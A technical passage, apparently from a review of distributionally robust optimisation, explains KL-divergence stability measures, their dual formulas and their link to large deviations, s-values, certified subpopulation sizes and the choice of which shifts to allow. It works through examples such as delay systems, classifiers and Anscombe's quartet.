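The true frontier depends on the unknown distribution P, so the 2017 paper estimates the frontier with the bootstrap, which creates new data sets by drawing cases from the original sample with replacement. For each new data set, the analyst finds the best decision at each value of δ and computes the mean and variance of the decision's outcome on the original data. At each δ, the analyst averages the means and the variances across the new data sets, then adds the variance of the means to the average variance. The resulting pairs of mean and variance form the estimated frontier.

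One test used 50 months of returns on ten industry portfolios, from April 1968 to June 1972. Here δ has the same role as λ in the exponential tilt, so a higher δ means a larger set. Based on the frontier, a δ between 2 and 5 seemed reasonable, because beyond 5 each further reduction in variance lowered average utility noticeably more. Choosing by the average alone gave a δ of 0, or no robustness. Confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99% gave δ values of 30, 31 and 33. In three later periods, the last of which ended in March 1985, the portfolios based on these confidence levels had low variance but substantially lower average utility.

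The comparison is evidence against sets that have to contain a whole distribution, but it is weak evidence against those of Duchi and colleagues, which only have to bound an average. Gotoh and colleagues made their 95% set large enough to contain 95% of the resampled distributions. A typical resample of 50 months is more than 0.5 nats from the original sample, while 3.84/(2n) is only 0.04 nats.

A frontier shows how much performance the user gives up for protection, but not how likely the user is to need that protection. Two hospitals with identical data would get the same curve even if only one was about to change its scanners. The curve also depends on the type of set. The 2025 paper warns that different sets can lead to conflicting conclusions about which decision is robust, such as ordering more stock or ordering less.

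### Distances between past years and sites

A more direct approach is to measure the size of past shifts. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020), which studies how to choose an action for each person using past data, does this with voting records from many cities. It estimates the KL divergence between a held-out 20% of the cities and the other 80%, and uses that estimate to set the radius. It also checks how the results change as the radius goes from 0 to 0.4.

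The estimate required grouping the voters' characteristics, since any combination present only in the held-out cities would have made the divergence infinite. Coarse groups hide differences, so the measured divergence is never larger than the full one. The figure of 0.024 nats for Cleveland, for example, reflects only the share of patients with sepsis and leaves out any difference in their ages or illnesses. Fine groups make sampling noise look like shift. Two samples of 500 people from the same population, sorted into 50 equally common groups, typically differ by about 0.1 nats.

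Transport distances avoid the infinite values. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) combines several data sources and measures the Wasserstein distance from each one to their barycentre, a kind of average distribution. It sets the radius around each source to this distance or slightly more, which ensures that the sets overlap. The radii therefore reflect real differences between sources, but they are meant for combining the data, not predicting the next shift.

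A user with records of many past shifts can choose a radius that has a stated probability of covering the next one. Guo does this with split conformal prediction. The method measures the distance between the predicted and actual distributions in each of a series of comparable past problems, then uses a high percentile of these distances as the next radius. The guarantee holds if the past problems and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A 95% guarantee requires at least 19 past problems, because the new distance then has a 1 in 20 chance of being the largest of the 20. Few hospitals or companies have 19 comparable shifts on record, and a steady trend would break exchangeability. In Guo's experiments on stock ordering and investment, learned and calibrated sets could be more reliable, but they did not always have smaller radii or lead to better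 decisions.

The radius can change as conditions change. *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) multiplies a starting radius by a factor and updates the factor towards a 90% target, using only results from past months. The paper describes its radius on real data as an empirical tuning rule. Such a rule can react to a new kind of shift only after the shift has begun.

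Expert judgement can fill some of the gaps in historical data. *Mixed-feature Logistic Regression Robust to Distribution Shifts* (2025) uses an interval for each numerical feature and the probability that the feature will stay within it, both based on historical data or expert judgement. If the probability is p and the interval extends u units either way, the penalty for moving that feature is −ln(1 − p)/u per unit. For a laboratory value that should stay within 2 units in 90% of cases, the penalty is 1.15 per unit. At 99% it doubles to 2.3, so the worst-case shift relies less on moving features that the expert considers stable. A separate hypothesis-testing threshold sets the overall radius. The method also performed well in tests with imprecise estimates.

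### Can users judge a radius?

Namkoong and colleagues argue that choosing a plausible size of shift is one of the biggest challenges in using measures of tail risk. They think analysts and engineers find it easier to say how much money they could lose or how many errors they could tolerate. The complaint is fair when the size is given as a raw number, since few people who run a hospital or a taxi fleet could say whether a shift of 0.1 nats is large.

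Past shifts, where they exist, are the best guide to choosing a radius because a proposed radius can be compared with them. A radius of 0.1 nats is about four times the difference in sepsis rates between Oregon and Cleveland, measured in the same units, and a doctor can discuss whether a new hospital might differ that much. The comparison is only useful if the next shift resembles the earlier ones. Measurements from San Francisco's smaller power cuts would have suggested too small a radius for the larger one in December 2025.

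Users can interpret a radius as a minimum subpopulation share without any record of past shifts. A KL ball of radius ρ covers every subpopulation with a share of at least exp(−ρ), which is 61% at 0.5 nats and 99.8% at 0.0019 nats. To choose the right share, users still need some knowledge of which groups matter.

Another way to address the complaint is to use the frontier, which expresses the choice of size in minutes or dollars. This works well for a user who mainly wants to know how much time or money robustness requires, but poorly for one who has to promise that a system will survive a particular change.

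A user who sets a threshold instead of the size of the uncertainty set still needs the same reference points to judge the resulting stability. Setting a threshold has a clearer advantage for ranking systems, because the operator can choose a maximum tolerable delay and prefer the system that reaches it only under a larger shift, without deciding how large a shift to expect.

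## The smallest shift that reaches a given error level

The stability of a system at a threshold y is the size of the smallest shift that raises its expected cost to y. With KL divergence as the distance, the definition is

I(y) = inf of D(Q||P) over all Q with E_Q[R] ≥ y

The definition of I(y) swaps the objective and the constraint in the definition of W(ρ). A higher I(y) means a more stable system. If the expected cost under P is already y or more, I(y) is zero, because P itself meets the condition. If y is above the highest cost that P can produce, I(y) is infinite. Between these limits, I(y) rises with y because fewer distributions reach a higher threshold.

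### The dual formula and the exponential tilt

The identity that led to the dual formula for W(ρ) also gives one for I(y). For any λ > 0, it splits D(Q||P) into D(Q||Q_λ), the divergence of Q from the exponential tilt Q_λ, plus λE_Q[R] − log E_P[exp(λR)]. The first part is never negative, and λE_Q[R] is at least λy if Q reaches the threshold. Every distribution that reaches the threshold therefore satisfies

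D(Q||P) ≥ λy − log E_P[exp(λR)]

The right-hand side does not depend on Q, so it is a lower bound on I(y) for every λ. The bound is exact if some tilt has an expected cost of exactly y. With Q equal to that tilt, D(Q||Q_λ) is zero and λE_Q[R] equals λy, so the two sides are equal. This gives the dual formula

I(y) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λy − log E_P[exp(λR)]

and the condition that fixes λ:

E_P[R exp(λR)] / E_P[exp(λR)] = y

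The left-hand side of this condition is the expected value of R under the tilt. It equals E_P[R] at λ = 0 and rises with λ, because its derivative is the variance of R under the tilt. So at most one λ satisfies the condition, and bisection can find it. Namkoong and colleagues credit the formula to Donsker and Varadhan, who published it in the 1970s.

Model A has an error rate of 5% on a large group and 30% on a small one, so its overall error rate reaches 15% when the small group's share rises from 20% to 40%. This raises the ratio of the small group's share to the large group's from 0.25 to 0.67, a factor of 2.67. The two groups' error rates differ by 0.25, so the tilt must satisfy exp(0.25λ) = 2.67, which gives λ = 3.92. The formula then gives 3.92 × 0.15 − 0.484 = 0.10 nats, the same value calculated earlier from the shares.

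The value of λ is also the slope of I(y). At a threshold of 15%, raising the threshold by one percentage point adds about 0.04 nats to model A's stability. The slope is zero at the expected loss without any shift and increases from there. A small rise above that level therefore takes almost no shift, and each further rise of the same size takes more additional shift than the one before.

### Normal and exponential costs

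For a normal cost with mean μ and standard deviation s, the dual formula maximises λy − λμ − λ²s²/2. The maximum is at λ = (y − μ)/s², and its value is

I(y) = (y − μ)²/(2s²)

The tilted distribution is the same bell curve with its mean moved to y. System A's delays have a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of 4 minutes, so its stability at 14 minutes is 16/32 = 0.5 nats.

An exponential cost with rate σ has a mean of 1/σ and a density proportional to exp(−σr). For λ below σ, E_P[exp(λR)] is σ/(σ − λ). The condition on λ gives λ = σ − 1/y, so the tilted distribution is another exponential, with mean y. Substituting this λ into the dual formula gives

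I(y) = σy − 1 − log(σy)

Here σy is the ratio of the threshold to the average cost, and the stability depends only on this ratio. The standard deviation of an exponential cost equals its mean, so a fair comparison is with a normal cost that has the same mean and standard deviation.

| Threshold, as a multiple of the average cost | Stability, exponential cost (nats) | Stability, normal cost (nats) |
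|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 6.7 | 40.5 |

The two costs are almost equally stable against a 20% rise, but against a tenfold rise the exponential cost has about a sixth of the normal cost's stability. It takes very high values far more often under P, so a smaller reweighting makes those values dominate the average. Two systems with the same mean and variance can therefore differ greatly in stability at high thresholds.

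With a tail heavier than exponential, stability is zero at every threshold. For example, delays might be lognormal, with a median of 1 minute and a log standard deviation of 1. Making delays of about 1,000 minutes occur once in 1,000 cases adds a minute to the average and takes a shift of about 0.02 nats. Making delays of about a million minutes occur once in a million cases has the same effect and takes less than 0.0001 nats. Longer and rarer delays can make the required shift arbitrarily small. *Measuring Distribution Model Risk* (Breuer and Csiszár, 2013) uses a similar construction to prove that W(ρ) is infinite for such tails. Zero stability here reflects the tail of the assumed distribution and does not show that ordinary changes in conditions would cause a failure.

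### The link to large deviations

In probability theory, I(y) is the large deviations rate function. It describes how fast the probability of a bad average falls as the number of cases grows, when no shift occurs.

Suppose m independent costs come from P. Their average reaches y only if their sum S reaches my, and then exp(λS) reaches exp(λmy). By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most E[exp(λS)]/exp(λmy). Because the costs are independent, E[exp(λS)] is E_P[exp(λR)] to the power m, so the bound equals

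exp(−m(λy − log E_P[exp(λR)]))

Choosing the best λ turns this bound into exp(−mI(y)), the Chernoff bound. *(Quasi)additivity properties of the Legendre–Fenchel transform and its inverse* (Pinelis, 2013) gives the version for a single random variable. By Cramér's theorem, the exponent cannot be improved, because for large m the true probability falls exponentially at rate I(y) per case.

System A's stability at 14 minutes is 0.5 nats. The probability that ten independent delays average more than 14 minutes is 0.08%, and the Chernoff bound on that probability is 0.67%. The negative logarithm of the true probability, divided by the number of delays, is 0.72 for ten delays, 0.62 for 20 and 0.53 for 100. This rate approaches the stability, 0.5, as the number of delays grows.

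If a long run of cases from P happens to have an average loss of y, the losses in that run usually look like a sample from the tilted distribution. The smallest shift that causes a failure therefore resembles the most likely way for a failure to happen by chance under P.

The rate does not give the probability that conditions will change. A hospital whose alarm has a stability of 0.5 nats can use the rate to work out how rarely chance alone would produce an unacceptable average over 100 patients, but not how likely next year's patients are to come from a different distribution.

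### Origins of the measure

Control engineers used a similar measure for physical systems long before statisticians applied it to data. According to *Stability radius and internal versus external stability in Banach spaces*, Hinrichsen and Pritchard introduced the stability radius in *Stability radii of linear systems* (1986) as a basis for studying the robustness of linear systems. A linear system changes over time according to a matrix, and disturbances die out if every eigenvalue of the matrix has a negative real part. *Computation of structured stability radii for Dissipative-Hamiltonian systems* (2025) defines the radius for complex systems as the size of the smallest change to the matrix that moves an eigenvalue to the imaginary axis. From there, an arbitrarily small further change can make the system unstable.

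The matrix with −1 and 100 in its top row and 0 and −1 in its bottom row has both eigenvalues at −1. Changing the 0 to 0.01 moves one eigenvalue to zero, so the stability radius is only about 0.01, much smaller than the eigenvalues suggest. Eigenvalues are as poor a guide to fragility here as held-out error is for a predictive model. In control theory, the engineer doesn't have to choose a threshold because instability is itself the failure, but with an error rate or a delay, someone has to decide what counts as failure.

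Minimum-KL shifts came into use in reliability engineering. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (Lemaître, Sergienko and colleagues, 2012) studies computer models of industrial systems, such as one that predicts a river's flood level for the design of a dyke. The engineer wants to know which uncertain inputs, such as the flow rate, most affect the probability of failure. The method sets a new mean or variance for one input and finds the distribution with that value that is closest to the original in KL divergence. For a change of mean, this is an exponential tilt of the input's original distribution. The method then reweights the simulations already run to compute the new failure probability, so the slow model doesn't have to be run again.

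Bachoc, Gamboa and colleagues (2018), in *Entropic Variable Projection for Model Explainability and Interretability*, applied the same idea to machine learning. They reweight a test set so that the average of one variable, such as age, reaches a new value, and plot the model's error rate against that value. They object to editing each case to make everyone older, because this ignores correlations between age and other variables and can produce unrealistic cases.

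Namkoong and colleagues credit these two groups with proposing the stability measure. Both groups solved the same minimisation, but they used it to choose a shift and then reported the failure probability or error rate under that shift, whereas stability is the size of the shift. Bachoc and colleagues' theorem covers stability because it allows a constraint on the average of any function of the inputs, the prediction and the true answer. If that function is the loss and the target average is y, the minimum divergence is I(y).

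In *The s-value*, Gupta and Rothenhäusler report the size of the shift on a scale from 0 to 1. The s-value is exp(−D), where D is the smallest KL divergence that brings a statistical estimate to zero. For the mean of a variable Z, the s-value is the lowest value of E_P[exp(λZ)] over all λ. Setting Z = R − y gives exp(−I(y)), so the s-value and stability carry the same information. The closer the s-value is to 1, the smaller the shift needed to overturn the finding.

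One example uses Anscombe's quartet, a textbook collection of small data sets with nearly identical regression lines. Two of them have a slope of 0.5 and a p-value of 0.00217, but their s-values are 0.465 and 0.63, which correspond to shifts of 0.77 and 0.46 nats. In the second, less stable data set, the points follow a curve that rises and then bends down, so putting more weight on the right-hand end flattens the slope. The search for the smallest shift may stop at a local optimum for estimates such as regression slopes, though not for means. The reported shift may then be larger than the true smallest one, which makes the finding look more stable than it is.

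Gupta and Rothenhäusler suggest treating an s-value above 0.6 as a signal of instability, although they expect people to use s-values mainly for ranking. This cut-off, which corresponds to 0.51 nats, is severe. For a normal variable, it flags as unstable any mean within about one standard deviation of zero, even if a huge sample leaves no doubt about the mean. In *Distributionally robust and generalizable inference*, Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann (2022) note that very small shifts can usually change the sign of an estimate if nothing restricts them. They recommend directional s-values, which let only chosen variables shift.

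Namkoong and colleagues extended the idea from statistical findings to the costs of operational systems and let the user set the threshold. They compared it to sensitivity analysis in causal inference. The finding that smoking causes lung cancer was credible partly because an unobserved cause, such as a hormone, would have needed an unrealistically strong effect to explain it away. Similarly, a system is credible if only an unrealistically large shift would make its cost intolerable.

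### Why the two measures are inverses

For the same distance, W and I contain the same information, because

W(ρ) ≥ y exactly when I(y) ≤ ρ

The conditions I(y) ≤ ρ and W(ρ) ≥ y are equivalent because each holds exactly when some distribution within ρ of P has an expected cost of at least y. If I(y) ≤ ρ, let Q be the nearest distribution to P that reaches y. Then Q lies within the radius, so W(ρ) ≥ E_Q[R] ≥ y. Conversely, if W(ρ) ≥ y, let Q be the worst distribution within the radius. Then Q reaches y at a distance of at most ρ, so I(y) ≤ ρ.

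The proof assumes that a nearest distribution and a worst distribution exist. If distributions approach but never reach the smallest shift or the largest error, I(y) < ρ still implies W(ρ) ≥ y, and W(ρ) > y still implies I(y) ≤ ρ. The two measures could then give different answers only when I(y) = ρ or W(ρ) = y.

For KL divergence, the dual formulas remove even this exception. Pinelis's proof, in the notation used here, takes ρ > 0 and y above the average cost. Then I(y) > ρ means that λy − log E_P[exp(λR)] > ρ for some λ > 0, or equivalently y > (ρ + log E_P[exp(λR)])/λ. Such a λ exists exactly when y is greater than the infimum of the right-hand side over λ > 0, which is W(ρ). So I(y) > ρ exactly when y > W(ρ), and negating both sides gives the inverse relation. Pinelis points out that an earlier proof by Rio tacitly assumed attainment.

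Breuer and Csiszár explain the same relation with a plot of log E_P[exp(λR)] against λ. The curve starts at the origin and bends upwards. The tangent with slope y meets the vertical axis at −I(y), and the tangent that starts at −ρ on that axis has slope W(ρ). One tangent therefore gives both measures, and the λ at which it touches the curve identifies the tilt that solves both problems. For system A, the tangent with slope 14 touches the curve at λ = 0.25 and meets the vertical axis at −0.5.

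A version of this result also holds for f-divergences and several other distances. For any radius ρ between zero and the radius where the worst case reaches its maximum, exactly one threshold y satisfies I(y) = ρ, and W(ρ) equals that y. Either the same distribution solves both problems or neither has a solution.

Beyond that point, the inverse relation still holds, but you can no longer recover the radius from the worst-case loss. For example, Model A's worst-case error rate stays at 30% for every radius from 1.61 nats upwards. There may also be no distribution that attains the minimum if the tail of R is slightly lighter than exponential, for example if its density falls like exp(−σr)/r³. Tilts then raise the expected cost only up to a certain level. To go higher, the shift has to add a very high cost with a very low probability, and a higher cost with a lower probability always reaches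 the same expected cost with a slightly smaller shift. I(y) is still well defined as the limit of these shift sizes, but no distribution attains it.

### How rankings cross

Because the worst-case delay and stability curves are inverses of each other, a system with a lower worst-case delay than another also has a higher stability at the corresponding threshold. Suppose system A has a lower worst-case delay than system B at some radius ρ, and let y be system B's worst-case delay there. System B's stability at y is then ρ. System A's delay cannot reach y within ρ, so its stability at y is higher. The same argument works in reverse. If the ranking changes along one pair of curves, it therefore also changes along the other, at the same radius and threshold.

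| Threshold (minutes) | Stability, system A (nats) | Stability, system B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.13 | 2.00 |

The systems tie at 14 minutes and 0.5 nats, where their worst-case delays were also equal. System A is more stable at 13 minutes because its average delay is lower, while System B is more stable at 16 minutes because its delays vary less.

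The choice of threshold can therefore change the ranking, just as the choice of radius can. An operator who guards against shifts of 0.2 nats will choose system A, while one who can tolerate an average error of up to 16 minutes may choose system B. Their methods don't conflict, because the operators would agree if they looked at the same point on the curves. If one system's worst-case curve lies below the other's at every radius, both methods give the same ranking.

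### Certified subpopulation size as a stability radius

A user of Li and colleagues' method can fix a maximum acceptable loss instead of a subpopulation share. The method then finds the certified subpopulation size α*, the smallest share α for which the worst subpopulation of that size still has acceptable loss. A small α* means the model works well even on small groups, while a large α* means it can fail even on a majority of the population.

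This is also a stability radius, but with a different distance. The distance from P to Q is now the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio, which is the greatest factor by which any case becomes more common. The subpopulations with a share of at least α then form a ball of radius log(1/α) around P. The worst-case expected loss over this ball is the CVaR, which rises continuously as α falls and reaches the acceptable limit at α*. The smallest distance at which the expected loss reaches the limit is therefore log(1/α*).

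Model A has a CVaR of 20% at a share of one third, so with 20% as the limit α* is one third and the stability radius is log 3 = 1.10. Its KL stability at the same threshold is 0.38 nats. KL stability can never be the larger of the two, because the KL ball of radius log(1/α) contains every subpopulation with a share of at least α. In terms of shares,

α* ≤ exp(−I(y))

This means that every subpopulation whose share is larger than the s-value, exp(−I(y)), has acceptable loss. For model A at 20%, KL stability guarantees this for groups above 68% of the population, while α* shows that it holds for all groups above 33%. Computing α* directly is therefore better for users who care about groups.

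With each delay treated as one case, α* is 53% for system A and 70% for system B at a threshold of 13 minutes, 38% for both at 14 minutes, and 17% for A and 6% for B at 16 minutes. The systems rank the same as with KL at every threshold because their delays are normally distributed. For normal delays, any distance that depends only on likelihood ratios gives a worst-case delay of μ + ks, where k depends on the distance and the radius but not on the system. Stability therefore depends only on the number of standard deviations between the mean and the threshold, which at 16 minutes is 1.5 for A and 2 for B.

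Namkoong and colleagues conjecture that the choice of distance matters less for stability than for distributionally robust optimisation, because stability concerns only a one-dimensional cost. The example supports this for distances based on reweighting, but the conjecture fails for optimal-transport stability, which measures how far the delays themselves have to move. System A had the lower worst-case delay at every radius under that distance, so it is more stable at every threshold above its average. A user who sets a threshold doesn't have to choose a radius, but still has to decide whether shifts reweight cases or move them.

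### Reading one value or a whole curve

"Within 0.5 nats, the average delay is at most 14 minutes" and "the average delay reaches 14 minutes at 0.5 nats" describe the same fact about system A. In practice, they differ in which number the user chooses and which one the user has to interpret. In a stability analysis, the user chooses the 14 minutes and has to interpret the 0.5 nats.

Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann recommend comparing such a value with the KL divergence between real data sets. If the finding has to hold in a new experimental batch, these would be data from different batches, and if it has to hold in a new country, data from different countries. For a sepsis alarm, one could compare the value with the KL divergence between Oregon's and Cleveland's sepsis rates, which is 0.024 nats.

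KL divergence is an average log likelihood ratio, so nats can also be interpreted as a measure of evidence. If the shift happens, each new case gives an observer who knows what to look for an average of I(y) nats of evidence that it has happened. At 0.5 nats per case, six cases typically favour the shifted distribution by a factor of about 20. At 0.024 nats, the same evidence takes about 125 cases. A more stable system therefore needs a larger shift to fail, and a shift just large enough to make it fail should also be easier to notice.

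An infinite stability applies only to the kinds of shift considered. Model B's stability at 15% error is infinite if only the groups' shares can change, but its error could still reach 15% if its accuracy within a group fell.

The two measures suit different tasks when there are several requirements. A hospital may have separate limits for missed cases, false alarms and waiting times. Stability measures all three in nats, so the hospital can see which limit the smallest shift would break. To find how bad each of the three could become under a shift as large as the last one, the hospital can use that shift's size as a common radius and compute three worst-case values. These values may come from different distributions, so they might not all occur together.

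Plotting the whole curve removes most of the difference between the measures and takes little extra work. For each λ from zero upwards, the analyst computes the expected loss under the tilted distribution and that distribution's divergence from P. Each λ gives one point that lies on both curves, so the analyst doesn't need to search for a particular radius or threshold. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann describe software that draws such a plot, showing the highest and lowest values an estimate can take at each size of shift. A reader can start from either a shift size or a tolerable loss and see whether a small change in it would alter the answer.

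Estimates at the far end of the curve are less reliable because they depend on the few worst cases in the data. An optimiser that has to select one decision from many also needs a radius, a threshold or some other rule to determine which part of the curve matters. An operator comparing two finished systems has a simpler task. The curves for A and B cross at 14 minutes and 0.5 nats, so the operator only has to decide which side of that point matters more.

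## Which kinds of shift are allowed

Analysts usually score a classifier by setting R to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss is the error rate. If the analyst allows any reweighting of the cases, stability depends only on the error rate. Two classifiers with the same error rate then have the same stability at every threshold, even if one spreads its errors evenly over the population and the other makes all of them on one group. To distinguish them by their stability, the analyst has to restrict which shifts are allowed.

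### Equal error, equal stability

Because R takes only two values here, a shift can raise the error rate only by making wrong predictions more common and right ones less common. The smallest shift from an error rate of e to y multiplies the weight of every wrong prediction by y/e and that of every right one by (1 − y)/(1 − e). Giving some wrong predictions more weight than others would add to the divergence without changing the error rate. The KL size of this shift is

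I(y) = y ln(y/e) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − e))

For an error rate of 10% and a threshold of 30%, this is 0.3 ln 3 + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.9) = 0.330 − 0.176 = 0.154 nats. The error rate e is the only property of the classifier in the formula. The worst-case loss over a KL ball is the inverse of this function, so it too depends on the classifier only through e. CVaR has the same defect, because the error rate in the worst share α of cases is e/α, capped at 100%.

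Hu, Niu and colleagues (2016) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that, for f-divergences in general, the classifier with the lower worst-case error rate always has the lower average error rate, as long as the worst-case error rate is below 100%. A developer who picks a model's settings by worst-case error will therefore pick the same settings as one who looks only at ordinary test error.

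Robust training has a related problem. Developers can't easily train on the error rate, which jumps when a prediction flips, so they train on a smooth substitute such as the log loss. Hu and colleagues show that, for a wide class of such losses, if P is known exactly and the model can take any form, robust training leads to the same predictions as the most accurate classifier for P. With limited data and a limited model, any point where robust training can settle is also one where ordinary training can settle if it uses a steeper loss, one that puts more emphasis on cases that are already badly wrong. The steeper loss makes the classifier more sensitive to outliers and does not, in general, protect its error rate under shift.

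None of this affects systems A and B from the earlier sections, because delays take many values. It matters whenever someone wants to set a threshold on the percentage of wrong predictions, the most familiar measure for a classifier.

### Core variables and conditional risk

The shift of 0.154 nats makes wrong predictions three times as common, even among people with identical records. Populations more often change in how many people are old, poor or ill. Namkoong et al. and Li et al. therefore ask the analyst to name some core variables Z, such as age or income. Only the distribution of Z can shift, while the distribution of everything else given Z stays as it was under P.

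Write ℓ for the loss on one case. The conditional risk, μ(Z) = E_P[ℓ | Z], is the expected loss among cases with a given value of Z. If Q changes only the distribution of Z, then

E_Q[ℓ] = E_Q[μ(Z)]

D(Q||P) = D(Q_Z||P_Z)

where Q_Z and P_Z are the distributions of Z alone. The first equation holds because the average loss at each value of Z stays the same, so only the frequency of each value matters. The second holds because the likelihood ratio of a case depends only on its value of Z. The earlier formulas therefore still work with μ(Z) in place of R, and stability becomes

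I_Z(y) = sup over λ ≥ 0 of λy − log E_P[exp(λμ(Z))]

Nobody observes μ(Z) directly, so in practice a second model has to estimate it.

Two hypothetical classifiers, C and D, are each wrong for 10% of people. C is wrong for 10% of every group, while D is wrong for 50% of one group that makes up a fifth of the population and for no one else. The variable Z indicates whether a person belongs to that group.

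| | Classifier C | Classifier D |
|---|---|---|
| Average error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Stability at 30%, any reweighting | 0.154 nats | 0.154 nats |
| Stability at 30%, only Z shifts | infinite | 0.38 nats |
| Certified subpopulation size α* at 30%, only Z shifts | 0 | 1/3 |

D's error rate reaches 30% when its weak group grows from 20% to 60% of the population, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, which is a shift of 0.38 nats. No shift in Z moves C's error rate from 10%, so even the smallest subpopulation defined by Z has an acceptable error rate under C. D's stability also rises from 0.154 to 0.38 nats when only Z can shift, because enlarging the weak group doesn't change the proportion of errors within it and so adds equal numbers of people whom D gets right and wrong.

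Hu and colleagues propose the same fix for training. The user sorts the cases into groups, and only the groups' shares can shift. The paper suggests grouping by the outcome, by a subtype such as the strain of flu, or by the time and place of collection. By the chi-squared formula given earlier, a shift of size ρ then adds at most √ρ times the standard deviation of the groups' error rates. That standard deviation is zero for C and 20 percentage points for D.

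They compared three ways of training a linear classifier on eight data sets, with a KL radius of 0.5 nats. The table shows four of the eight. Each cell gives the average error rate, then the worst error rate that a shift in the shares of the outcomes can produce within that radius, both in per cent.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Robust to any reweighting | Robust to shifts in outcome shares |
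|---|---|---|---|
| Blood donors | 22.4 / 62.3 | 26.7 / 53.5 | 33.4 / 36.7 |
| Census incomes | 15.3 / 30.4 | 15.4 / 30.4 | 18.7 / 19.1 |
| Satellite images | 25.2 / 39.5 | 30.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 39.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0 / 14.4 | 11.5 / 15.9 | 12.7 / 13.8 |

Training against any reweighting raised the average error rate on all eight data sets and lowered the worst-case error rate on only two. Training against shifts in the outcomes' shares gave the lowest worst-case error rate on seven of the eight, though on the satellite images it raised the average error rate by seven points without lowering the worst-case rate. The test used exactly this kind of shift, so training against it should do best. It is more informative that training against every reweighting gave so little protection against this simple one.

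### How much to put into Z

Adding a variable to Z can never raise a model's stability, because every shift that was possible before is still possible. Li and colleagues describe the choice of Z as a scale that runs from a single variable to all the inputs and the outcome. When Z contains all of these, μ(Z) is the loss on the individual case, so with 0-1 loss the result again depends only on the average error rate.

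The same problem can occur when Z contains fewer variables. Suppose Z contains all the inputs and the inputs determine the outcome, as when the input is a clear photograph and the outcome is whether it shows a cat. The classifier is then either right or wrong on each photograph, so μ(Z) is always 0 or 1 and stability again depends only on the average. For photographs, a better Z would be coarser, such as the camera, the country or the time of day.

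A weakness can go undetected if Z has too few variables. For example, a population might have equal numbers of young and old people, with half of each group living in the north and half in the south. A model errs on 20% of young northerners, 20% of old southerners and nobody else. Its error rate is then 10% in each age group and each region, so its stability at 15% is infinite if Z is age alone or region alone. If Z includes both variables, the error rate reaches 15% when the two weak groups grow from 50% to 75% of the population, a shift of only 0.13 nats.

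Li and colleagues found such a pattern in a model that predicts the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Its error varied much more across combinations of age and race than across age or race alone. They also show how to derive a minimum subpopulation share from such groups. To protect patients aged 50 or over of every race, the analyst can find the smallest of these groups, which makes up 5% of the warfarin data, and guard against every subpopulation of at least that size. The guarantee then also covers groups of 5% or more that the analyst did not list, provided that Z describes them.

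Z can also be the outcome, such as whether a patient has sepsis in the case of a sepsis alarm. This choice assumes that only the frequency of sepsis changes and that the alarm catches the same share of septic patients everywhere. The comparison of Oregon with Cleveland in the first section relied on this assumption, which was only approximately true because the alarm distinguished septic patients from other patients better in Cleveland.

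There is no accepted rule for choosing Z. In their study of doctor's visits, Namkoong and colleagues used judgement to pick short lists from 396 variables, and they leave a principled way of selecting Z to future research. In the meantime, computing stability for several plausible lists at least shows whether the ranking of the models depends on the choice of list.

### Directional s-values and Anscombe's quartet

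Besides the general s-value, which is near 1 when a small KL shift can bring a statistical estimate to zero, *The s-value* defines a directional version, in which only the distribution of a chosen variable can shift. For the mean of a quantity V, with Z as the chosen variable, the directional s-value is

s_Z = inf over λ of E_P[exp(λE_P[V | Z])]

As with the general s-value, setting V = ℓ − y gives stability on another scale, here exp(−I_Z(y)). The definition also covers regression slopes, where it can distinguish fragility caused by too simple a model from fragility caused by noise in the outcomes.

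Anscombe's quartet, whose four sets of 11 points share a fitted slope of 0.5, illustrates the difference. These are the values that Gupta and Rothenhäusler computed:

| Set | Shape | General s-value | Directional s-value (only x shifts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Noisy straight line | 0.465 | 0 |
| 2 | Smooth curve | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 3 | Straight line with one point far above it | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Ten points at one x value, one point far to the right | 0 | 0 |

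In set 1, a general shift can flatten the line by putting more weight on points that lie high on the left and low on the right. A shift in x alone leaves the average y at each x unchanged. If those averages lie on a straight line, every mix of x values gives the same slope, so the slope never reaches zero and the directional s-value is 0. Rothenhäusler and Bühlmann give the general result that if a linear model is correct, its average residual is zero at every x, and no reweighting of x can change its coefficients. When only x can shift, the directional s-value therefore measures how well a straight line describes the data.

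In set 2, x almost completely determines y, so a general shift can do no more than a shift in x, and the two values agree.

The directional value of zero for set 1 depends on the smoothing as well as the data. Each x value occurs only once, so reweighting the x values is the same as reweighting the points, unless the calculation first smooths the data to estimate the average y at each x.

The general value for set 3 looks wrong. The two rightmost points in the set are (13, 12.74) and (14, 8.84), so a line through them slopes steeply downwards. Splitting all the weight equally between these two of the 11 points takes a shift of ln(11/2) = 1.70 nats, and the slope reaches zero before the shift gets that large. The true s-value is therefore at least exp(−1.70) = 0.18. The search probably stopped at a local optimum, which Gupta and Rothenhäusler warn can happen.

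The s-value for set 4 is zero because no reweighting can make the slope zero or negative. The ten points at x = 8 have y values between 5.25 and 8.84, so their weighted average is always below 12.5, the y value of the single point at x = 19. By this measure, the slope is perfectly stable, even though it depends entirely on that one point and the line would be flat if the point's y value were 7. Finding this weakness requires a measure that allows the values of the cases to change, not just their weights.

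Directional s-values can also guide the collection of new data. *The s-value* gives the example of a job programme that has run in New York and may move to Boston. The analyst first computes a directional s-value for each characteristic of job seekers, to find the ones that most affect the estimated benefit. If age is one of them, the analyst finds the average age of job seekers in Boston, applies the smallest KL shift that gives the New York data this average, and estimates the benefit again. This needs only a few summary figures from Boston, but it assumes that the programme works equally well in both cities for people with the same recorded characteristics.

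### Pricing moves and weights together

Blanchet and colleagues combine reweighting with changes to the cases themselves. Every case in the data starts with a weight of 1. A perturbation can move a case from x to x′, change its weight to w, or do both, and it costs

θ₁ × w × d(x, x′) + θ₂ × (w ln w − w + 1)

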